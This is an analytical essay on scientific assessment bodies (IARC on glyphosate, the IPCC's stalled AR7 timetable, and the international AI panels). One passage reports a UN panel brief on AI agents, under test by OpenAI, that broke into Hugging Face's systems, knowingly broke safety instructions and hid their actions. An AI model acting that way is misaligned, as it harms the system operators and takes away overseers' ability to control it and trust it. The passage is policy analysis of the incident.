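IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, convenes groups of scientists to judge whether an agent can cause cancer under some circumstances. It classifies agents by this *hazard* and does not estimate the *risk*, which depends on how much of the agent people encounter. Processed meat and tobacco are both in its top group because the evidence that each causes cancer is strong, although smoking is far more dangerous.

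Proposition 65, a law that California voters passed in 1986, requires the state to list chemicals that cause cancer. Certain IARC classifications lead to a listing without any new review by the state. Businesses with at least ten employees must then warn people before exposing them to the chemical, unless the exposure is low enough to pose no significant risk.

In March 2015 an IARC group classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The group found limited evidence in people, mainly of a link to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also judged it unlikely to cause cancer.

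IARC and the European authority were both assessing hazard, so the distinction between hazard and risk, which people often use to explain this disagreement, does not account for it. The two bodies used different evidence. IARC considered only publicly available studies, while regulators also counted unpublished ones that companies had submitted. IARC gave weight to studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, whereas the European authority concentrated on glyphosate itself. The two bodies also interpreted some of the same animal tumours differently. There were problems on both sides. IARC's rules kept out unpublished data from a large study of American pesticide users, which later found no overall link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. In 2022 a US appeals court threw out the EPA's conclusion on cancer because the agency had not followed its own guidelines.

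California listed glyphosate in July 2017. The required warning would have told shoppers that the state *knew* the chemical to cause cancer. That claim was stronger than IARC's "probably" and contradicted the state's own earlier assessments. Monsanto failed to overturn the listing, but farm groups and manufacturers persuaded the federal courts to block the warning. An appeals court upheld the block in November 2023, ruling that forcing companies to print such a disputed statement violated their freedom of speech.

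The classification also had a much more expensive effect that no statute had provided for. Cancer patients sued Monsanto for failing to warn them about Roundup, and their lawyers cited IARC's finding to juries. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, agreed in 2020 to pay about $10 billion to settle most of the claims then pending. In February 2026 Monsanto proposed a further settlement of up to $7.25 billion to cover current and future claims. The US Supreme Court had agreed that January to decide whether federal pesticide law blocks such lawsuits when the EPA has approved a label without a cancer warning. If the Court rules that it does, IARC classifications will lose much of their force in American courts.

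The money at stake made IARC's scientists a target for Monsanto's lawyers, who demanded documents from American members of the glyphosate group and questioned its chair under oath. Some of this scrutiny was useful, because the public learned from it that the chair had known of the unpublished data. But an expert who volunteers for a week of meetings in Lyon does not expect to spend years dealing with subpoenas, and others may decline the next invitation.

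### Strength or exposure?

Legal force has so far done the IPCC more good than harm. Judges have relied on findings that almost no government disputes and have made the difficult choices about fairness and national shares themselves, so critics of Urgenda mostly attack the court. Legal force has caused more trouble for Codex and IARC because the laws that use their work name them in advance. Anyone who stands to lose from a standard or a classification therefore knows which meeting to influence or which scientists to discredit.

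The IPCC may not keep this advantage. Government lawyers can now see which kinds of IPCC statement courts cite, and their colleagues will negotiate the next summaries with that in mind. The negotiators would have most reason to resist figures for groups of countries, like the range in Urgenda, which governments already fight hard over.

How much freedom governments keep also depends on how the law uses the advice. The Dutch state could have defended a smaller cut if it had explained why that was responsible, and the WTO allows a country to be stricter than Codex if it has assessed the risk. Both rules require governments to justify departing from the experts' advice, but allow for cases where the experts are wrong or their finding does not apply. Proposition 65 required California's officials to list glyphosate, even though they had reviewed the evidence themselves and reached a different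 view.

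## How governments delay, underfund or leave a panel

A government that does not want a finding quoted in court or in a treaty decision can do more than bargain over the summary. The IPCC's member governments also decide when its reports come out, what the chapters cover and how much the secretariat may spend, and any of them can leave the panel. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can delay a decision. In the current cycle, AR7, they have failed for nearly three years to agree on publication dates for the three main reports.

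### Six sessions without a timetable

Governments settled the schedules for the IPCC's previous two cycles "with little difficulty", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025). For the current cycle, they agreed in Istanbul in January 2024 to publish the closing Synthesis Report in 2029, but set no dates for the three working group reports that come before it (Keating, 2026, *Q&A*). In Sofia later that year, the working groups' co-chairs proposed publishing all three between May and August 2028, but governments again failed to agree on dates.

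The third attempt, in Hangzhou in early 2025, overran by more than 30 hours, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Governments agreed on the outlines of the three reports but not on when to publish them.

In Lima that October, the co-chairs suggested May, June and July 2028 for the reports. Some governments objected that this was too tight, so the co-chairs moved the impacts report to July and the mitigation report to September, and lengthened the review periods. Grenada called the result a "compromise of a compromise" and said that most governments supported it. Russia and China still wanted to extend the cycle's reports into 2029. Governments finally authorised work for 2026 only, which Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had called the "worst option" earlier that week.

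Skea left the timetable off the provisional agenda for the March 2026 meeting in Bangkok because he expected the talks to fail. Saudi Arabia, India, China and others had it restored on the first day, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). Some countries with little money had already decided not to attend. Saudi Arabia warned that postponing the question of the timetable could leave the IPCC without a budget.

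This is what happened in Addis Ababa in October. Delegates reduced seven proposed schedules to four, ran out of time, and went home with neither a timetable nor a budget. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four:

| | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
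| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Option 1 is the co-chairs' revised plan from Lima. Option 3 draws on submissions from Saudi Arabia and India.

### Why 2028 matters

The second global stocktake, which ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028, is supposed to guide the next round of national pledges. In the first stocktake, governments took their figure for cutting emissions from the IPCC's sixth assessment. If the new mitigation report came out in July 2029, delegates at COP33 would have to use figures from 2022 or sources that governments have not approved, which are easier to dispute. The International Court of Justice has held that decisions like the stocktake's can show what the Paris Agreement requires, so a figure in the stocktake could later matter in court.

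Delegates will review the evidence for the stocktake in a technical phase that ends in June 2028. All four options schedule the impacts and mitigation reports too late for that phase, but under options 1 and 4 both reports could still reach ministers before the summit.

Skea said in April 2026 that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision on the timetable by the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting. When the session resumed online in December, governments put off that decision until their Singapore meeting in March 2027. This misses Skea's deadline, but governments are still arguing about 2028. That date may still be possible because the authors have kept working and had produced their first rough drafts by March 2026.

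### Is more time a fair request?

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal in arguing for later dates. In Addis Ababa, India said it had "profound concerns" about whether scientists from developing countries could take part properly, and that the IPCC has wider purposes than monitoring a particular climate process. Saudi Arabia complained that reviews overlapped and that approval sessions were scheduled too close together for governments with few officials. Kenya had called a slower schedule a "great equaliser" at the earlier meeting in Lima. Bomzan, who writes for Third World Network, a group of NGOs, points out that the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, leaving them less than three years to finish in time for the stocktake.

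The rules also do not tie the IPCC's schedule to the stocktake. In 2017, governments considered matching the two by shortening the assessment cycle to five years, extending it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. Their task group could not agree. Under the rules, the IPCC should still coordinate its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible, as Skea noted in Lima.

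The complaint about capacity is reasonable. Most governments did not review the physical science report in the last cycle, and an environment ministry with two climate specialists would benefit from a longer review. More time would do less to fix the shortage of research from poorer countries, because option 3 would delay the impacts and mitigation reports by only nine or ten months compared with option 1. That is too little time to fund, carry out and publish many new studies.

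But many of the countries with the least capacity want the earlier dates. The Alliance of Small Island States and the least developed countries group pushed for 2028, as did many rich countries (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Vanuatu argued that late reports would leave governments without important information before major negotiations. In Bangkok, the Cook Islands said that the co-chairs' schedule allowed enough time for reviews, and the Netherlands said that missing the stocktake would "significantly lower" the reports' relevance to policy. Lisa Schipper, an author in the previous cycle, told Carbon Brief that refusing to set a deadline was "a clear tactic" for playing down climate science.

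Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, was more sympathetic to the objectors. She thought they had "serious and genuine concerns" about fairness in climate modelling, and that the co-chairs had not engaged with them enough. She was less convinced by their complaints about review times and holidays, because small island states and many of the least developed countries did not raise these problems. She suspected the objectors had other reasons that they would not state publicly.

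The rest of the record supports her suspicion, at least for the governments leading the objections. In Lima, the co-chairs offered longer reviews and wider gaps, but the objections continued. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia, India and Russia asked for a rule that "external factors" should not affect when reports come out. A shortage of staff does not explain that request, because the rule would stop the IPCC from timing its reports for the stocktake even if every ministry had plenty of time to read the drafts. Kenya may have different motives from Saudi Arabia and may want more time for the reasons it gives.

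The deadlock has also made it harder for poorer countries to take part. When talks in Addis Ababa overran, many of the smaller countries most vulnerable to climate change had to leave before the end, according to Al-Monitor's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026). Before the online session in December, more than 30 African countries warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries managed to join, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session.

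### Outlines and budgets

Governments can also keep a subject out of a report before drafting begins. Skea said that the talks over outlines in Hangzhou "had some of the quality of an approval session". The outline for a report on how to measure carbon dioxide that countries capture or remove from the atmosphere took two sessions to settle. It included a chapter on removing the gas directly from seawater and other bodies of water. Saudi Arabia wanted the report to cover every technology that experts recognise. Antigua and Barbuda, France and Germany opposed the chapter because they doubted that the methods were effective, legal or safe for the environment.

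Governments dropped the chapter on removing carbon from the sea in Lima and agreed to hold an expert meeting instead. Countries use IPCC methods to compile their emissions inventories, so this leaves them without an agreed way to claim credit for carbon they remove from the sea. The countries that narrowed the report included some of the strongest supporters of a 2028 timetable, so oil exporters are not the only governments that use outlines to limit what a report covers.

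Governments also have influence over the IPCC through its budget. The IPCC's trust fund, which depends largely on voluntary contributions from governments, pays for meetings, translation and the participation of experts from developing countries. In the first half of 2025 the fund received 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent 2.9 million. It had started the year with 17.8 million, so the IPCC could absorb the shortfall for a while. By March 2026 the secretariat warned that the money would probably run out soon without larger contributions or spending cuts. Skea was less worried, and told Carbon Brief that the IPCC would get into serious difficulty during this cycle only if low contributions coincided with high spending.

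The more urgent danger was that governments would not let the IPCC spend the money it had. According to Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and contributing author, the secretariat could not have paid for its daily work or for authors and delegates to meet in person without an approved budget. The dispute over dates had spread to the budget because some governments rejected spending plans that they thought favoured a particular timetable. The month planned for an author meeting, for example, can imply a publication date.

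Governments reached a deal on the IPCC's 2027 budget early on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the existing budget ran out. The IPCC announced that it could continue all the work it had planned for the cycle. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

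Accounts of who gave way differ. *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, an AFP story in La Nación, puts the budget at about 10 million Swiss francs and cites a French diplomatic source who said that the opponents of 2028 had wanted a partial budget but backed down after China changed its position. Carbon Brief reported three days later that the budget was in fact partial, and that Skea considered it a "severe compromise". Carbon Brief's account is more convincing because it fits what two of the IPCC's leaders said about the deal.

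### The United States leaves

The United States has gone further than any government in the timetable dispute. The Trump administration, which also opposed the UN AI Panel, kept its delegates away from the Hangzhou meeting in 2025. On 7 January 2026 the president signed a memorandum ordering his government to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC, IPBES and the UNFCCC.

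The United States had supplied 30% of all direct contributions to the IPCC since the panel was founded, but gave nothing in the first half of 2025. The budget is small. If the other 194 members split the 10 million francs for 2027 equally, each would pay about 52,000 francs. Other governments made up for the missing American money during Trump's first term, and Skea saw signs in March 2026 that they would do so again. Sweden, for example, promised to raise its contribution by 150%.

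The withdrawal has affected federal scientists more than university scientists, many of whom are still working on the seventh assessment. They can continue because authors do not represent their governments and because organisations with observer status can also nominate experts. When the US government stopped nominating people in 2025, a group of American universities with that status, hosted by the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, began collecting nominations. The trust fund mainly helps experts from developing countries, so American authors presumably need other funding for travel.

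By leaving, the United States also gives up its power to block text, which it used against the investment figure in 2022. Saudi Arabia, which sided with the United States in the Katowice dispute over the 1.5°C report, has stayed in the IPCC and can still object to every date, budget and sentence. So far, its objections have disrupted AR7 more than the loss of American money has. The American withdrawal may also be easier to reverse, because any UN member can belong to the IPCC and a later president could send a delegation again.

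### Does obstruction prove influence?

Governments have spent six sessions fighting over the next IPCC reports, which may be a sign that the IPCC is influential. The timing offers some support for this. The first stocktake ended in December 2023, and the dispute began in Istanbul a month later. Option 3 would also allow the physical science report to appear before COP33 while holding back the two reports that deal most with damage and with cutting emissions. A government might propose this if it feared how the stocktake would use those two reports. But the IPCC normally publishes the physical science first, so a government that only wanted longer gaps between reports might propose much the same dates.

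Even if the objectors do fear the reports, this shows only what they expect the reports to do, and they could be wrong. When decisions need consensus, a delegation can block one with almost no consequences for itself, so even a small chance of an awkward paragraph in 2028 may be reason enough to object.

The experience of other panels also counts against inferring that a panel has influence because governments fight over its reports. Governments fought over the 2008 agriculture assessment and the latest *Global Environment Outlook*, and neither has had much visible effect on policy. The ozone panels have probably had more influence than either, although governments never negotiate their text.

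Some of the obstruction in AR7 has little to do with the science. In Bangkok, governments could not approve the records of their three previous meetings, partly because they disagreed about whether to name the countries that had spoken. Those records don't affect any country's emissions, so the dispute more likely came from mistrust built up over several bad meetings. Once governments had linked the budget to the timetable, they could also use a dispute over one to win concessions on the other. The American withdrawal is even weaker evidence of the IPCC's influence, because a president who leaves 66 organisations and treaties at once has probably not judged how much influence each one has.

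The island states' behaviour is better evidence that the reports matter to governments. Saudi Arabia can object with little effort, but Vanuatu and Antigua and Barbuda have to find scarce staff and money to keep arguing for a 2028 deadline at session after session. They evidently think that giving negotiators an IPCC report at COP33 would be worth the effort, though they too may be expecting more from it than it can deliver.

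## The scientific panels on AI and their record so far

Since 2023, governments have set up two international bodies to assess research on AI. Governments have no vote on what either body writes, so they cannot delay its reports as a few governments have delayed the IPCC's AR7. Both bodies have reported quickly and drawn a lot of attention, but it is hard to find a government that has made a different decision because of them.

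### One proposal, two bodies

The wish for a shared scientific account of AI predates ChatGPT and was one reason for the Global Partnership on AI, a research forum of 28 countries and the European Union. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the matter urgent, and in 2023 executives, researchers and politicians began to call for an "IPCC for AI". That October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an expert panel modelled on the IPCC. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, also cited the IPCC when he announced that he would ask other governments to back an international report on AI science.

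He got their backing at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the International AI Safety Report came out of it. The UN took a separate route. Secretary-General António Guterres's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel, according to Minkara (2026). Governments agreed to create one in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and settled its terms in August 2025.

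Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argued for two bodies because no single one could do everything people wanted from an IPCC for AI. Including every country makes a process slower, and insisting on peer-reviewed research rules out the newest evidence, much of which companies hold. They recommended that the UN panel work as the IPCC does, over several years and with close government involvement, while a separate group of scientists reported annually on the most advanced systems. Governments kept the scientists' annual report, but they made the UN panel annual too and had its scientists write without government involvement.

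| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Governments' say over the text | Approve the summary line by line | Advise through nominees | None |
| Full report | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year |
| Main audience | UN climate talks | AI summits | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

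### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union supported a "state of the science" report on the risks of advanced AI, with an initial mandate of one year. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, so it leaves out face recognition and video recommendation algorithms, although both already affect many people. It also leaves out the benefits of AI, which many governments care about at least as much as the risks.

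Britain chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. He is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field. He leads a team of writers from several countries and disciplines, who review published research on what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well developers can test and control them. Some of that research has not been peer reviewed, because AI researchers often publish important results without waiting for a journal.

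Governments take part through an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Members comment on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has full editorial control. If they still disagree with him, he can note their dissent in the report. In the interim edition, the Irish member objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". Bengio and his team published the objection as a short dissent and kept the text as they wanted it. In an IPCC plenary, the same complaint could have occupied a contact group for days and led to a deletion.

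The interim edition came out in May 2024 for the summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the summit in Paris. In the autumn of 2025 the team issued shorter updates, the first of them on new capabilities and what they implied for risk. The second full edition followed in February 2026, in time for the summit in New Delhi. Each edition therefore had an audience of ministers within weeks, an advantage IPCC reports currently lack. But the summits are a loose series with a new host each time and no treaty behind them, and no host has to put the findings to a decision.

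### How the UN AI Panel came to be so independent

The UN General Assembly founded the panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. It synthesises existing research and may not address military uses of AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country.

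Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have on the UN's AI panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* gives an account by Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries resisted any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Nearly everyone wanted to protect it from large technology companies, and many also wanted to protect it from the UN's own agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and money.

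*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested that a council of 40 elected states approve the annual report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Any state on the council could have added a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would also have required a two-thirds majority. This would have given governments some control over the text without the individual vetoes that cause most of the IPCC's troubles. The General Assembly did not adopt the proposal, and the resolution it passed, without a vote, gave governments no role in approving reports.

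The agreement did not last until the members were appointed. Guterres proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom it accused of close links to a state-owned bank. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

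The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, rejects the panel, but two American scientists sit on it because members do not represent their governments.

### A report in three months and a brief in two

The members first met in March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to children's safety.

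The panel's central finding is that AI systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or control them. It cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It finds no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also stresses that the industry is highly concentrated. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so most countries depend on systems they cannot build or inspect. Governments face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which good evidence for a rule may come too late for the rule to help.

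The members also acknowledged that they could not tell whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth, or how AI will affect employment. They counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, such as laws, standards and companies' voluntary promises, but found little evidence about which of them work. This lack of evidence may matter most to officials who already accept that AI is risky and want to know what to do.

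Five days later, the panel presented its findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the General Assembly created in the same resolution. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Guterres, however, told governments not to wait.

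The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It examines how AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and act on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) places the breach between May and July. Policy experts were discussing it by 23 July, at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, so the panel published its assessment about two months after the breach became known. The IPCC took almost three years to deliver its report on 1.5°C after governments asked for one. The comparison is slightly unfair to the IPCC, because the AI panel studied one incident rather than thousands of papers and released its brief as an "advance unedited version".

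In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio listed three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that lets the system do so. He said all three had come together outside a laboratory for the first time. The immediate lesson the panel drew was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, so safeguards designed today may fail against agents that can understand and plan around them.

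The panel concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people can keep control of more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as of how companies run themselves, and pointed to aviation and medicine, where people report incidents and let outsiders examine them.

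### Company employees and missing rules

By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. He doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence, since some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unwelcome research by their staff.

The panel's four company employees cannot outvote the other 36 members, and they know things about advanced systems that academics have to guess at. The IPCC also accepts company employees. But outsiders can judge this arrangement only if they know which interests each member has. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest to the UN, and to keep doing so after appointment, but it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points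 out that the panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology industry) but gives no amounts or conditions, and contains no declarations of interest from individual members.

They said explicitly that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended the panel, so she is hardly hostile to the idea. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made a harsher allegation, accusing the panel of close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed. Readers have little to check such a charge against while the declarations stay private. The UN could quickly fix this by publishing them.

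The second complaint is about procedure. IPCC member governments decide in plenary how authors handle evidence, errors and conflicts of interest, but the AI resolution has almost nothing on these subjects. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Britain urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreement, and to publish what they agreed.

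Five months later, Tucker and colleagues could not find a published method in the preliminary report. The panel says its task is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but it mostly presented a broad consensus and added that no member had to endorse every point. It warned that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on their evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Tucker and colleagues also asked why the panel gave so much space to the most advanced systems and catastrophic risks, a choice that matches the research interests of some prominent members.

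In the panel's partial defence, it had three months, called the report preliminary and plans to consult outside experts more widely before the next one. The IPCC had no procedure for correcting errors until 2011, after the glacier affair and 23 years after it was founded. The worry is that the AI panel is taking on controversial subjects much earlier. If somebody finds a serious mistake in the brief on OpenAI, the panel will have to work out how to handle it while the company, its rivals and the American government watch.

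### A definition without people in it

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to how the panel defines AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union's AI Act restored the word "designed". The UN panel left out both that word and any mention of objectives, and described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this makes AI look as if nobody made it, and that governments will repeat the omission in their policies.

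The OECD started the shift in wording, and its 2023 definition has not stopped European law from placing duties on the companies that build AI. Elsewhere in its report, the panel wrote that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm, a sentence that Salvaggio himself quotes with approval. A definition in a scientific report does little damage by itself, but it could matter more if a legislature copied it into a statute and a company then argued that nobody had designed the behaviour at issue. Governments have borrowed such technical details before, as when the Kyoto Protocol used a methane figure from an IPCC report.

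The September brief revived the same disagreement. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the panel of treating the breach mainly as a failure to give AI the right goals. They see a failure of corporate oversight for which the law already has remedies. The panel did say that people had overlooked basic security, but it called the agents' behaviour the graver concern, and the critics reject that ranking. Both descriptions can be true of one incident. The description a government prefers will affect whether it turns first to liability law or to research on training methods, so the panel was steering policy a little even though it recommended none.

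### No approval, and no duty to respond

Neither UN officials nor governments review or approve the panel's findings, which makes it easier for the panel to publish criticism that a government might oppose. The brief names OpenAI in its title. If governments had needed to agree on every line, the United States could have blocked the brief, and very likely would have, because it criticised an American company so soon after the event.

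Government approval has helped IPCC findings stand up in court and in climate talks. By contrast, a government that dislikes a finding of the UN AI Panel can later say truthfully that it never agreed to it. The Safety Report has the same weakness, though this reply would be a little more awkward for a government whose own nominee sat on the advisory panel and recorded no dissent.

A scientific panel can influence policy without government approval of its reports, as the ozone panels show. But the members of the Montreal Protocol have to hold a review after their experts report, and that duty made governments listen. The UN AI Panel is as independent as the ozone panels, but no one has to hold a review after it reports. The General Assembly requires the panel to present its report at the Global Dialogue and "encourages" UN agencies to take its work into consideration.

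The panel may lose its audience before its members' terms end. The General Assembly has scheduled only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, but the members serve until February 2029. Governments may decide to continue both the panel and the Dialogue when they review the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's next session, which opens in September 2027.

### What governments have done with the reports

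Both bodies have done well at the most basic level of influence, getting their reports noticed by people who could act on them. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) describes a February 2026 session where Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the head of Britain's AI Security Institute discussed the Safety Report's new edition. Ministers from dozens of countries were in Geneva for the UN report. Two days after the September brief came out, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. The IPCC took much longer to reach so many senior officials.

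There is less evidence about whether the reports changed beliefs. At the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, participants thought that international forums were converging on a common list of risks, including job losses, biological threats and deepfake harassment, partly because of the two reports. This is the impression of people who follow the subject professionally and spoke anonymously. Nobody has asked officials for their estimates before and after reading either report, as Bosetti and colleagues did with climate negotiators in Paris.

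The two reports are also less independent of each other than the remark implies. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cited the 2026 Safety Report as its source when it set out the evidence dilemma. That citation is the best-documented use of the Safety Report so far, and it comes from another advisory body. Officials should not count agreement between the two reports as two separate confirmations.

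The strongest hint of uptake comes from laws that may draw on the Safety Report. Participants in the same meeting said that California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, draws on the report in its rules for reporting incidents. They also said that Chinese AI law uses the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. If they are right, legislators in two rival countries have used the report to decide which dangers to track. That would put it on the third rung within two years of its first edition.

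The remarks need checking against the statutes and their drafts before anyone relies heavily on them. By the participants' own account, California also drew on an expert report that the state had commissioned, so legislators might have written the same rules without the international report. Chinese officials could also have arrived at the division into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk by themselves, since it is a fairly natural one. Stronger evidence of the international report's influence would be a draft that changed after January 2025 in a way that follows the report's wording.

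Summit texts provide little evidence of the panels' influence, mostly because of their dates. Leading AI companies made a set of voluntary safety commitments at Seoul in May 2024, but the interim Safety Report had come out only days before. In June 2026 the G7 leaders called for AI systems that are safe for children by design, two weeks before the UN panel raised similar concerns about children. In both cases drafts or private conversations could have passed on the panels' ideas earlier, but the published reports cannot have been the cause.

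The co-chairs' summary of the Geneva dialogue agrees with the panel's report on capacity-building because both were answering a demand that developing countries had made for years. The summary stresses moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, according to CADE. The panel had made almost the same point a few days before the meeting, under a heading that says the AI divide "is not just about access". But the developing countries' bloc had already insisted on capacity-building when the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, six months before it had any members. In consultations before the dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote the summary themselves, so it commits no government to anything.

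Official strategies have not visibly changed. In Geneva the European Union supported a credible, independent scientific baseline, which endorsed the panel but did not draw on its findings. Around the same time it finalised a package that delays the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. In an executive order of 2 June, the United States asked developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models and expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. Both decisions were well under way before the UN panel published anything, so they can't be used to judge its influence. They do show that two editions of the Safety Report had not persuaded either government to impose stricter rules on a faster timetable.

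So far, the UN AI Panel has only received attention. The Safety Report has also received attention, and it may plausibly have shaped the categories in two sets of laws, though this is unconfirmed. Nothing yet connects either to a change in how an AI company trains or tests its systems, which would be the fourth rung.

It would be unreasonable to expect much more by now. The UN panel's first report is five months old, and its members regard it as preliminary. Even the IPCC's clearest success, the climate convention, came almost two years after its first assessment, and governments were already considering a treaty when they received that report. The AI panels have no comparable negotiations to inform. The closest equivalent is the consultations that the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must hold with governments to look for "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. The UN panel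 will have its first real case of uptake if a finding from its next report appears there in language that governments have agreed to and were not already using before the panel wrote it.

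## Where the comparison between climate and AI breaks down

The IPCC's successes followed a rough pattern. Scientists assessed published research, governments accepted the result, negotiators turned it into a target or a date, and legislators and judges applied it in their own countries. People who called for an "IPCC for AI" in 2023 hoped for something similar. But AI changes much faster than the climate, companies hold much of the evidence, nobody has agreed on what to measure, and governments are competing to lead in AI. Better panel design can remove only some of these obstacles.

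### Speed

The UN AI Panel reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. This figure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models and measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need for it. In METR's data, the length doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since then.

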